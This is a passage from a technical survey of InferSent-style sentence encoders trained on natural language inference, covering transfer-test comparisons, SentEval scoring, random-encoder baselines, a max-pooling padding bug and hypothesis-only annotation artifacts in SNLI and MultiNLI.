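Other results suggest that the features are only part of the explanation. Conneau and colleagues trained the same BiLSTM-max encoder to classify the sentiment of single sentences, without pairs or matching features. Its correlation was 0.55, up from 0.39 for an untrained encoder, which is over half of the improvement that SNLI training gave. Sileo and colleagues kept the matching features but trained the encoder to predict the connective between two sentences, such as "however". This gave a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the same design trained on AllNLI, so the inference labels evidently contribute something that the features don't.

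### The training recipe

Conneau and colleagues trained with SGD on batches of 64 pairs. After six drops in development accuracy, the learning rate reaches the value at which training stops. They made ten passes through about 550,000 training pairs, or roughly 86,000 weight updates, in less than a day.

They also list a "weight decay of 0.99", which is probably the number the learning rate is multiplied by after each pass through the training data. Weight decay usually means a penalty on large weights, but a penalty of 0.99 would be too strong for the network to learn anything.

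### Why inference might teach general vectors

Conneau and colleagues chose NLI because it depends on meaning. There is also some reason to expect the encoder to produce general vectors, because it encodes each premise separately from its hypothesis. A premise about two dogs in a field might be paired with a hypothesis about the number of animals, what they are doing or where they are, so the vector should hold all of this information. Conneau and colleagues describe the information needed for inference as "generally discriminative and informative".

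Their evidence is that training on SNLI worked better than training on other labelled data. The table gives each encoder's average accuracy over five tasks for which they list a score for every encoder: product reviews, subjectivity, opinion polarity, question type and paraphrase detection. The translation, caption and dictionary encoders, and the details of how they were built, come from Hill and colleagues.

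| Training task | Network | Word vectors | Vector size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | ignores word order | learned in training | 500 | 72.7 |
| English–French translation | recurrent | learned in training | 2,400 | 77.7 |
| Dictionary definitions | ignores word order | pretrained | 500 | 81.2 |
| None | BiLSTM-max | GloVe | 4,096 | 83.7 |
| Film-review sentiment | BiLSTM-max | GloVe | 4,096 | 84.4 |
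| SNLI | BiLSTM-max | GloVe | 4,096 | 86.1 |

An untrained BiLSTM-max beats all three encoders from Hill and colleagues. The top half of the table is therefore weak evidence on whether training on translation or captions is worse than training on inference, because the network, the word vectors and the vector size all change along with the task. Wieting and Kiela (2019) make the same criticism of comparisons between InferSent and SkipThought in *No Training Required*.

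The comparison with sentiment is much cleaner, and the lead is 1.7 points. Dataset size is still a confound, since SNLI has eight times as many examples as the sentiment data, which has about 70,000. Sentiment is also a narrow task, so beating it does not show that inference is special among tasks that involve meaning.

Predicting connectives is a more competitive alternative to NLI as a training objective. In *DisSent*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2017) trained a BiLSTM-max encoder of the same size as InferSent's, with nearly the same training procedure, to predict which word links two clauses from a novel. For example, "because" fits in "I was late to class because I missed the bus", while "so" fits in "I was sick at home, so I missed the class". A parser extracted 4.7 million such pairs, so nobody had to label them. Nie and colleagues report results comparable to InferSent's on some transfer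 tasks and better on others.

Sileo and colleagues used the same encoder and matching features for both tasks, with about a million inference pairs and 400,000 connective pairs. The inference encoder averaged 79.1 over eight tests and the connective encoder 77.0. Almost all of this gap comes from two tests, STS14 and SICK. SICK is itself an inference dataset, and STS14 measures similarity of meaning, which is close to what the inference labels record. The inference encoder led by 0.8 points on film reviews and by 0.1 on question types.

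Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) made the broadest comparison in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* They trained one BiLSTM design on many different tasks and tested each version on the nine GLUE benchmark tasks.

| Pretraining task | GLUE average (development data) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.2 |
| English–German translation | 68.1 |
| English–Russian translation | 68.4 |
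| Film-review sentiment | 68.6 |
| Connectives | 68.6 |
| Next sentence (SkipThought style) | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI | 69.1 |
| Language modelling (predicting words from context) | 70.4 |

MultiNLI scored highest among the tasks with human labels, but it beat random weights by only 0.9 points, and repeated runs of the random encoder varied with a standard deviation of 0.4. MultiNLI is also one of the nine target tasks. Language modelling did better overall, though its whole lead over MultiNLI comes from one target task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Unlike in InferSent, the target classifiers receive the encoder's output for every word, plus the original word representations. They therefore depend less on what the encoder has learned, which shrinks the gaps in scores.

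The later *SimCSE* (2021) makes a better case for the inference data, although with a different objective. It trained a transformer encoder with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. With the same number of training pairs, entailment pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI worked better than the other labelled datasets it tried. One possible reason is that the people who wrote the pairs reused fewer words. Word overlap between the two sentences was 39%, compared with 60% for duplicate questions from Quora and 55% for machine-made paraphrases, so an encoder can't match entailed sentences by shared words alone.

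Together, the controlled comparisons support a weaker claim than the original one. Inference is a good source of training pairs, particularly for vectors used to measure similarity, but much of InferSent's lead over earlier supervised encoders probably came from better word vectors, a different network and more dimensions.

### Asking for explanations as well as labels

A three-way label carries little information about a pair of sentences. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds a written explanation of the label for every pair in SNLI. If a man holds a stick in the premise and is empty-handed in the hypothesis, the explanation would be that holding a stick means using your hands. Explanations are also harder than labels to guess from the wording of the hypothesis. A model that received only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations.

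Their model, e-InferSent, keeps InferSent's encoder and classifier and adds an LSTM that writes the explanation one word at a time from the matching features. The loss is a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{explanation}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that gave the best label accuracy on the development data. The weighting matters because the explanation loss adds up over all the words and would otherwise dominate.

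Label accuracy on SNLI was 84.0% both with and without explanations, averaged over five runs. The sentence vectors improved slightly. They were significantly better than those of a retrained InferSent on four transfer tasks and significantly worse on one. The largest gain was on STS14 similarity, where the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Accuracy on opinion polarity rose from 88.5% to 88.8%.

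Camburu and colleagues also checked whether generating any text would have the same effect. They trained a version that reproduced the premise and hypothesis instead of explaining the label, and it was significantly worse than InferSent on six tasks and better on two. Its correlation on STS14 fell to 0.50. So the content of the explanations seems to matter, even though the model trained to explain its labels did not learn to do so very well. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

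### Training on several tasks at once

If training on one task makes an encoder discard some information, training on several should make it discard less. Subramanian, Trischler and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Learning General Purpose Distributed Sentence Representations via Large Scale Multi-task Learning*. Their encoder, GenSen, is a bidirectional GRU shared by six tasks: predicting the next sentence, predicting the previous one, translation into French, translation into German, parsing and NLI. Each task has its own output network. Each update uses a batch from one of the five non-NLI tasks, chosen at random, and a batch of NLI pairs is added after every ten updates. Training took a week on one GPU, and only about 1 million of the 124 million training pairs were for NLI.

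| Training tasks | Average difference from InferSent (AllNLI), ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Next sentence | −2.56 |
| + French and German translation | +0.01 |
| + NLI | +0.99 |
| All six tasks, larger encoder | +1.48 |

Without any inference data, Subramanian and colleagues' training mixture matched InferSent. Adding inference data raised the score by about a point, but the encoder grew in the same step, so the data may not account for the whole gain. The sentence vectors in these tests join the outputs of two separately trained encoders. Before inference data was added, one of the encoders processed sentences in only one direction, and afterwards both were bidirectional. Subramanian and colleagues also chose between max pooling and the last hidden state separately for each test, an option that InferSent did not have.

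The improvement was uneven. The six-task version raised accuracy in classifying question types from 88.2% to 93.0% but lowered it on one sentiment task from 84.6% to 83.2%. When Subramanian and colleagues compared sentence vectors directly by cosine, a five-task version without parsing did worse than InferSent on three of five similarity datasets. On the 2016 set, for example, its correlation with human ratings was 0.66, while InferSent's was 0.71.

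## Transfer tests and how much the training adds

Most of the transfer scores so far come from fitting a small classifier to the sentence vectors of a frozen encoder. If the classifier does well, the vectors must hold the information the task needs. But a good score doesn't show that the encoder's training put it there. InferSent, for example, starts from GloVe vectors, which may already hold most of it.

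### How SentEval scores an encoder

By 2017 researchers mostly agreed on which tasks to use, but each group ran them with its own code. The datasets are small, so a difference in preprocessing or classifier settings could change the results noticeably. Conneau and Kiela (2018), in *SentEval*, put the tasks into one toolkit with fixed settings. The user supplies a function that turns a batch of sentences into vectors, and the toolkit does the rest:

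1. It sorts the sentences by length, passes them to the encoder in batches, and stores the vectors.
2. It fits a logistic regression to the training vectors. With two classes and a sentence vector $s$, this predicts the probability $\sigma(w \cdot s + b)$, and only $w$ and $b$ are learned.
3. It tries several strengths of a penalty on large weights and keeps the one that works best on validation data.
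4. It reports accuracy on the test data or, where people rated sentence pairs on a scale, the correlation with their ratings.

Four of the datasets have no fixed test set, so the toolkit uses ten-fold cross-validation on them. Each tenth of the data serves once as test data, and the toolkit chooses the penalty using the other nine tenths.

These are the main tasks, with examples from the two papers that introduced InferSent and the toolkit.

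| Task | Example | Answer | Fits a model to the vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film reviews | "Too slow for a younger crowd, too shallow for an older one." | negative | yes |
| CR, product reviews | "We tried it out christmas night and it worked great." | positive | yes |
| SUBJ, subjectivity | "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but doesn't need to." | subjective | yes |
| MPQA, opinion polarity | "don't want" | negative | yes |
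| TREC, question type | "What are the twin cities?" | location | yes |
| SICK-E, inference | "A man is typing on a machine used for stenography" / "The man isn't operating a stenograph" | contradiction | yes |
| SICK-R, relatedness | "A man is singing a song and playing the guitar" / "A man is opening a package that contains headphones" | 1.6 out of 5 | yes |
| STS14, similarity | "Liquid ammonia leak kills 15 in Shanghai" / "Liquid ammonia leak kills at least 15 in Shanghai" | 4.6 out of 5 | no |

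SST, another set of film reviews, works like MR. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases, and the task in the STS Benchmark (STSB) is to rate similarity, as in SICK-R. The toolkit also includes a retrieval task, which involves learning to match captions with photographs. Conneau and colleagues report that InferSent trained on SNLI ranked a correct caption first for 42.4% of photographs, compared with 37.9% for SkipThought.

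For tasks with sentence pairs, the classifier receives the same matching features that were used to train InferSent. SICK-E favours InferSent because it was trained on the same kind of task with these features.

Unlike in the other tests, the toolkit scores STS14 with the raw cosine, without fitting any parameters. Useless dimensions affect the cosine, whereas a logistic regression can learn to ignore them, so the same vectors can do well with a classifier and badly with the cosine.

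### The scores from 2017

Here are some of the results that Conneau and colleagues published in 2017. The STS14 column gives Pearson correlations, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent. SkipThought-LN is the version of SkipThought with layer normalisation.

| Encoder | MR | CR | TREC | SICK-E | STS14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 78.7 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 78.6 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM-max, untrained | 77.5 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 0.39 |
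| SkipThought-LN | 79.4 | 83.1 | 88.4 | 79.5 | 0.44 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on SNLI | 79.9 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM-max, trained on AllNLI | 81.1 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 0.70 |

Training on SNLI raises the STS14 correlation from 0.39 to 0.68, but it raises accuracy on film reviews only from 77.5% to 79.9%. Averaging the GloVe vectors gives 78.7% on film reviews. On SICK-E, the untrained network scores 4.8 points higher than the GloVe average, and training on SNLI adds another 2.9 points.

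The untrained network does worse than the GloVe average on STS14, although it uses the same word vectors and does better on three of the other four tasks. Its random weights presumably distort the distances between sentences but preserve most of the information, so a classifier can correct for the distortion. Training the encoder seems to matter most when no further model is fitted to the sentence vectors.

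Even on STS14, other methods reached similar scores without inference data. SIF, which averages GloVe vectors with less weight on common words and then adjusts the result, scored 0.69. Paragram-phrase, a set of word vectors tuned on paraphrases, scored 0.71.

The original SkipThought reached 92.2% on question types, above both versions of InferSent, and SkipThought-LN had the best score on subjectivity. Adding MultiNLI to InferSent's training data improved its results on reviews but not on question types or SICK-E.

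### Random encoders of the same size

Conneau and colleagues gave the untrained network one row in a long table and said little about it. Wieting and Kiela studied how accurate a classifier could be with an untrained encoder. They built three random encoders on top of GloVe, each producing 4,096 numbers per sentence, as InferSent does. Below, $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence.

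The simplest is BOREP, short for "bag of random embedding projections". It multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and pools the results:

$$h = \operatorname{pool}(We_1, \dots, We_n).$$

The matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 300 columns, with entries drawn uniformly from $\pm 1/\sqrt{300}$, or about ±0.058. BOREP ignores word order because it pools by taking either the mean or the maximum. An optional last step sets negative numbers to zero.

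RandLSTM is InferSent's network with random weights:

$$h = \operatorname{pool}(\operatorname{BiLSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_n)).$$

The weights come from the range $\pm 1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about ±0.022, because each direction has 2,048 hidden units.

The third is an echo state network (ESN), a simpler recurrent network designed to work with random weights. In the version that Wieting and Kiela used, the state after word $i$ is

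$$h_i = g(W^{\text{in}}e_i + W^{\text{rec}}h_{i-1}),$$

where $g$ either does nothing or sets negative numbers to zero. One such network runs in each direction, and the encoder takes the maximum over words, as InferSent does. In most cases the influence of early words fades as long as the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W^{\text{rec}}$ is below 1. Otherwise small differences at the start of a sentence could grow with every word. Wieting and Kiela tuned this eigenvalue, the range of the input weights and the share of recurrent weights set to zero.

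They initialized each random encoder with five seeds and averaged the scores. For comparison, they retrained InferSent on AllNLI with GloVe vectors, after fixing a fault in its pooling. The last column below is the average over all ten tasks, with correlations multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Size | MR | CR | TREC | SICK-E | STSB | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 300 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 70.5 | 79.9 |
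| BOREP | 4,096 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 88.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
| RandLSTM | 4,096 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| ESN | 4,096 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 83.1 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| InferSent, retrained | 4,096 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 84.5 |

InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points, with leads ranging from zero on subjectivity to 3.4 points on product reviews. The best of the three random encoders was chosen separately for each task, which slightly favours them, but using the ESN for every task raises InferSent's average lead only to 1.8 points. A random ESN achieves about 60% of InferSent's improvement over the GloVe average.

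Wieting and Kiela give no spread for InferSent, which they seem to have trained only once, so the smallest leads, such as the half point on SST, could be chance. They also chose the random encoders' settings separately for each task, but a single choice for all tasks gave similar results.

The best random encoder scored 0.4 points higher on average than SkipThought-LN. But SkipThought-LN used older word vectors, so this comparison doesn't show how much training on neighbouring sentences helps.

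They also replaced GloVe with random word vectors, which lowered the random encoders' scores by 5.4 points on average, about three times the drop from skipping the inference training. The loss was 8.6 points on film reviews but only 1.4 on SICK-E. This makes sense because the random vector of a word missing from the training data carries no information about sentiment, but it still shows whether the same word occurs in both sentences of a SICK-E pair.

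The 5.4-point figure leaves out one strong baseline. Pooling random 4,096-dimensional word vectors worked better than projecting random 300-dimensional ones, scoring 72.1% rather than 69.3% on film reviews. Random vectors have also done well in later tests. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, suitable post-processing brought averages of random vectors almost level with representations from the transformer BERT on similarity tasks.

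Inference training can add more than 1.7 points on other tests. All ten tasks, including STSB, fit a model to the vectors, so the comparison leaves out the raw cosine test, where training had made the biggest difference. The tasks also depend heavily on which words are present. Wieting and Kiela found that trained encoders did better on some tests of grammar and word order, and that the transfer tasks apparently don't reflect this advantage well.

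### Why random dimensions help a linear classifier

Wieting and Kiela explain the strength of random encoders with a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and divide them into two classes in every possible way, which gives $2^p$ labellings. The theorem counts the labellings for which a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes perfectly:

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

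Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Consider a labelling of the old points that a boundary can separate. If the boundary can be made to pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can only go on one side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p, N-1)$ labellings of the first kind, and

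$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1).$$

With four points, the formula gives 8 separable labellings out of 16 in two dimensions, 14 in three and all 16 in four. In general, every labelling is separable when $p \le N$, and exactly half are when $p = 2N$. When $N$ is large, the separable share drops from nearly all to nearly none as $p$ increases through a narrow range around $2N$.

These numbers matter for SentEval because its datasets have about as many examples as the vectors have dimensions. CR has about 4,000 examples, so each classifier trains on at most 3,600. Almost no random labelling of that many points is separable in 300 dimensions, but every labelling is separable in 4,096. MR has up to 9,900 training examples, so 4,096 dimensions are too few to separate most random labellings, but 24,576 would be enough.

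The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. BOREP can violate this badly. If it takes the mean and skips the step that removes negative numbers, its sentence vector is $Wa$, where $a$ is the ordinary GloVe average. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then computes

$$w \cdot (Wa) = (W^{\top}w) \cdot a,$$

which is just a linear classifier on the 300 original numbers. The extra 3,796 dimensions make no new labelling separable. The random encoder needs a non-linear step, such as taking the maximum, to benefit in the way that Cover described. (Sentence-pair tasks are an exception, because the absolute difference and the product are themselves non-linear.)

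A bigger limitation is that the theorem counts labellings of known points and does not predict accuracy on new sentences. If a classifier could fit random labels on CR, fitting the real ones is no evidence that it has found anything useful. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a newer theorem. It proves that two classes with different means and limited variance become linearly separable with near certainty as the dimension grows, but warns that more dimensions do not always give a better model.

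Wieting and Kiela tested this by increasing the vector size to 24,576. Scores mostly kept rising, though BOREP seemed to overfit on SICK-E and STSB. The ESN reached 92.2% on question types and 85.1% on SICK-E, compared with 90.8% and 84.1% for the retrained InferSent at its normal size. They also used a random projection to match InferSent's vectors to the larger size. This lowered its correlation on SICK-R from 0.885 to 0.795, which partly explains why the gap looks smaller at that size.

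Some newer encoders benefit little from large vectors. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that classification accuracy hardly fell when the vectors of two encoders based on large language models were cut to 8 numbers, 0.2% of their original size. But an older encoder, E5-large, lost about 13 points when its vectors were cut to 128 numbers.

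### Zeros in the maximum

Some of InferSent's published accuracy came from a programming fault. The code pads the shorter sentences in a batch with zeros to match the longest. These zeros should not affect the sentence vector, but the first version of Facebook's code included them when it took the maximum.

Suppose a dimension has the values −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for the three words of a sentence. The maximum should be −0.1, but if the batch also contains a longer sentence, the padding adds a zero and the maximum becomes 0. The same happens in every dimension whose true maximum is negative, so many entries of the vector become exactly zero. A sentence encoder is supposed to process each sentence alone, but here the vector for the same sentence can change with the other sentences in the batch. The second released version replaces the zeros with −1,000,000,000 before taking the maximum, so the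 padding no longer affects the result.

Wieting and Kiela found that sparse vectors were much more common in one class than in the other, so these vectors may have done more than add noise to the test scores.

| Dataset | Examples with sparse vectors | Share of these in the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 23% | 91% |
| CR | 59% | 82% |
| MPQA | 8% | 70% |
| SUBJ | 23% | 92% |

The classifier could use sparsity to help predict the label. About 64% of all CR examples are positive, so if 82% of the sparse ones are positive, only about 38% of the others are. A classifier that used only sparsity would get about 74% right, ten points better than one that always answered "positive".

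The most likely cause of the pattern is how SentEval sorts the sentences. Its code orders sentences of equal length by label, with the positive class last. When a batch contains two lengths, the shorter sentences, which receive the padding, come from the end of their group and are mostly positive. (Wieting and Kiela say the longer sentences are affected, but Facebook's code pads only the shorter ones.) CR is the smallest of the four datasets and has fewer sentences of each length, which would explain why so many of its batches mix lengths. Sentence length does not explain the pattern, because its correlation with the label was low in these datasets and zero in CR.

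The fault raised scores even for an untrained encoder. RandLSTM scored 84.0% on CR when the maximum included padding and batches were sorted, compared with 78.7% in the main experiment, which pooled correctly. The fault also changed the ranking of trained encoders. GenSen, the multi-task encoder, has the same pooling fault. With sorted batches it led InferSent on subjectivity by 94.1% to 92.5%, but with unsorted batches both scored 92.4%. SST scores hardly changed, because only 3.5% of the training vectors were sparse, which gave the classifier little chance to learn the clue.

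With correct pooling, the retrained InferSent scored 83.4% on CR instead of the published 86.3%, and 79.7% on MR instead of 81.1%. Its accuracy on question types rose from 88.2% to 90.8%. Retraining may account for some of these changes. The 2017 table is safest for comparing the trained and untrained BiLSTM, since both probably had the pooling fault. The GloVe average has no padding problem, so the published results overstated InferSent's lead over it on CR. That lead was 7.8 points in the published results and 4.8 in Wieting and Kiela's.

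### What else the protocol rewards

The cosine tests also have a problem, which affects the strongest evidence for inference training. Eger and colleagues tested nine encoders on the STS Benchmark by raw cosine, then again after normalising the vectors. To normalise them, they subtracted each dimension's mean over the whole dataset, divided by its standard deviation, and then scaled every vector to length one.

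| Encoder | Correlation, raw | Correlation, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| SIF with GloVe | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| USE | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Normalisation shrank InferSent's lead over the GloVe average from 0.26 to 0.05, so most of the original lead was due to the scale and offset of the dimensions, which anyone can correct without labelled data. The rise from 0.39 to 0.68 on STS14 may partly have the same cause, but Eger and colleagues did not include an untrained BiLSTM, so it is unclear how much normalisation would have raised its score. Still, an encoder whose dimensions are already on a suitable scale is a practical advantage for someone who uses the raw cosine.

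Eger and colleagues also criticise the choice of classifier, which can favour one encoder over another. Logistic regression takes little compute and keeps the focus on the vectors, but people who use sentence vectors often put a stronger network on top. Eger and colleagues cite results from Subramanian and colleagues in which replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised GenSen's score by 3.4 points and InferSent's by 2.2. Conneau and Kiela saw no improvement for InferSent or SkipThought, but the GloVe average rose from 83.0% to 85.2% on question types. That fits the argument about dimensions, since a non-linear classifier can make up for some of what a small vector lacks. Eger and colleagues recommend comparing vectors of equal size, reporting at least two classifiers, and treating normalisation as a setting to tune for each encoder and task.

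Potash (2019), in *The Effect of Downstream Classification Tasks for Evaluating Sentence Embeddings*, makes a more abstract objection, based on a table with a row for every sentence and a column for every label in every test task. If linear classifiers must predict all the columns from the sentence vectors, the ideal vectors are the ones that best compress this table into a few numbers per row. Potash argues that this compression becomes the real goal of the representation, and that sentences with more labels are harder to compress. An encoder could then score best simply because the chosen tasks happen to depend on the information it keeps. SentEval's choice of tasks is narrow, since MR, CR, SST and MPQA all test whether an opinion is favourable.

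SentEval also lacked tasks such as search and clustering, where programs compare sentence vectors directly. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) included these in *MTEB*, a benchmark with 58 datasets and eight types of task. They found that SimCSE did well on sentence similarity but poorly on clustering and retrieval. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard, and *MMTEB* (2025) extends it to more languages and kinds of task.

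Researchers still test frozen encoders on transfer tasks, although the benchmark has changed. MTEB fits a logistic regression for its classification tasks, and *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) does the same with eleven frozen encoders on SST and MR, two film-review datasets that researchers were using before InferSent.

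## Labelling habits in the training data

Anything that inference training adds to the sentence vectors comes from pairs that people wrote on request. SNLI's workers wrote nearly 230 hypotheses each on average, in equal numbers for the three labels. People who do this hundreds of times develop routines, and when the routines differ by label, a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

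### How the instructions shaped the sentences

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found the three main habits together in one SNLI item, whose premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | replaces details with something more general |
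| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | adds a purpose |
| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | adds a negation |

Each item can be labelled correctly, and the problem appears only across thousands of items, when certain words become signs of a particular label. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" become signs of entailment, "tall", "favorite" and "because" signs of neutral, and "nobody" and "no" signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" also indicates contradiction, since it conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and so does "cat", probably because many of the captions are about dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions, presumably because negating the premise is the easiest way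 to write one.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example of entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the telltale words, and their neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Their example of contradiction has pets sitting on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) analysed part of SNLI in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* and found that 81% of the 477 hypotheses with "couch" were contradictions. But workers may have thought of the couch themselves, since putting someone on a couch is an obvious way to contradict a premise that they are running.

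The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length, and workers kept their hypotheses short. Entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter than neutral ones because generalising takes fewer words than adding a detail. Sixty percent of entailed hypotheses have at most seven words, while the median neutral one has nine.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

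Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these habits predict the labels by training fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

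The classifier must reach these scores by combining many small cues, including phrasing, because even the five words most closely associated with contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) collected phrases of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that predict a label. For example, 95.9% of the SNLI hypotheses that start with "A" and any two words and end with "outdoors" are entailments. A classifier that used only such phrases reached 64.4% on SNLI, and one that used only single predictive words reached 60.2%.

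*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of test with InferSent's encoder. It kept nearly all of InferSent's training procedure but gave the classifier only the hypothesis vector. This model scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development data. With both sentences, InferSent scores 84.5% on SNLI.

Poliak and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On the other four, including SICK, it scored exactly the same as that baseline. Those four may still contain artifacts. They are the smallest of the ten, with 10,000 examples or fewer, so the model may have had too little data to learn any. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation helped to predict the labels in SICK.

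A model can score well without the premise for reasons other than careless writing. On the SPR dataset the model reached 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label, partly because the hypotheses include statements that anyone can judge without a premise, such as "Mr. Falls was sentient". On FN+, whose hypotheses replace a word of the premise with a possible paraphrase, the model seems to have relied on grammar. Bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations", and the model learned to label these as not entailed.

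### Accuracy on the hard examples

To test whether models use such clues, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "hard" otherwise. They then tested three models that compare the two sentences directly. One of them, ESIM, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on matched MultiNLI, where it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. Liu and colleagues later ran InferSent on the same hard subset of SNLI and got 69.3%.

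Gururangan and colleagues write that the bulk of the models' success comes from the easy examples. These account for about 72% of ESIM's correct answers, but they also make up about 67% of the test set. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard examples is better evidence that the models rely on artifacts, though artifacts may not explain all of it. If a worker's label is wrong or debatable, fastText is more likely to miss it, so the hard subset probably has a disproportionate share of bad labels.

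Liu and colleagues used their phrases to build a stricter test. Its hard examples contain only phrases that point to a wrong label, and its easy examples contain only phrases that point to the right one. InferSent trained on SNLI scored 97.2% on the easy examples and 58.9% on the hard ones. A model that always chose the label the phrases point to would get every hard example wrong, so InferSent must also use the premise. RoBERTa, a transformer that processes both sentences together, scored 98.9% on the easy examples and 75.8% on the hard ones.

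### What the clues do to a shared encoder

The term $b_k \cdot v$ in InferSent's classifier depends only on the hypothesis, and training can lower the loss a good deal through this term alone. A classifier that gives each label a probability of one third has a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. One that gave its most likely label a probability of 69%, split the rest evenly between the other two and was right 69% of the time would have a loss of 0.83.

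Training can still lower the loss further by using the premise, but the clues reduce how much the encoder learns from comparing the sentences. The gradient for a pair depends on the errors $p_k - y_k$. Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks", and the classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 from the wording alone. The error for the correct label is then only 0.05, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that gives all three labels equal probability. The pair therefore hardly changes the encoder, even if the classifier has made no use of the skateboarder in the premise.

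In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) demonstrated an extreme case with strings of letters. A premise entailed a hypothesis if both started with the same letter, but in the training data every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". A version of InferSent with separate BiLSTMs for premise and hypothesis learned to check for the "c", and failed on test pairs that lacked it. In SNLI, clues in the hypothesis point to the right label only about two thirds of the time, so a model has much more to gain from using the premise than it did in the letter data.

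In InferSent itself, one network encodes both sentences. Any change to it that makes label clues easier to read from $v$ therefore also affects how it encodes premises and, later, the film reviews and questions in a transfer test. It is less clear that this does harm. Low scores on hard examples show that the classifier has learned bad associations, but a transfer test does not use that classifier.

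There is less evidence about the sentence vectors. In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov and colleagues trained a classifier on hypothesis vectors from a frozen random encoder, and it got 63.3% of SNLI's labels right. So most of the label information is present before the encoder learns anything. This information is largely ordinary content, such as whether somebody is asleep, which a good sentence vector should record. The worry is that the encoder fails to learn other things because the clues made them unnecessary. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this.

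InferSent's 86.3% accuracy on SICK is mildly reassuring, because Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did no better on that dataset than always guessing the most common label. Most of InferSent's accuracy there must therefore come from comparing the two sentences.

### Removing or down-weighting the giveaway pairs

One possible remedy is to delete the training pairs that contain telltale phrases. Liu and colleagues did this for InferSent and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of pairs at random.

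| SNLI training data | All test pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| 44% left, random deletion | 82.8 | 96.9 | 56.0 |
| 44% left, telltale phrases deleted | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |

Deleting the telltale pairs removed more than half of the data but raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.6 points. It lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 3.6 points. With a stricter rule that left only 4% of the data, accuracy on hard examples fell to 56.0%, lower than with no deletion.

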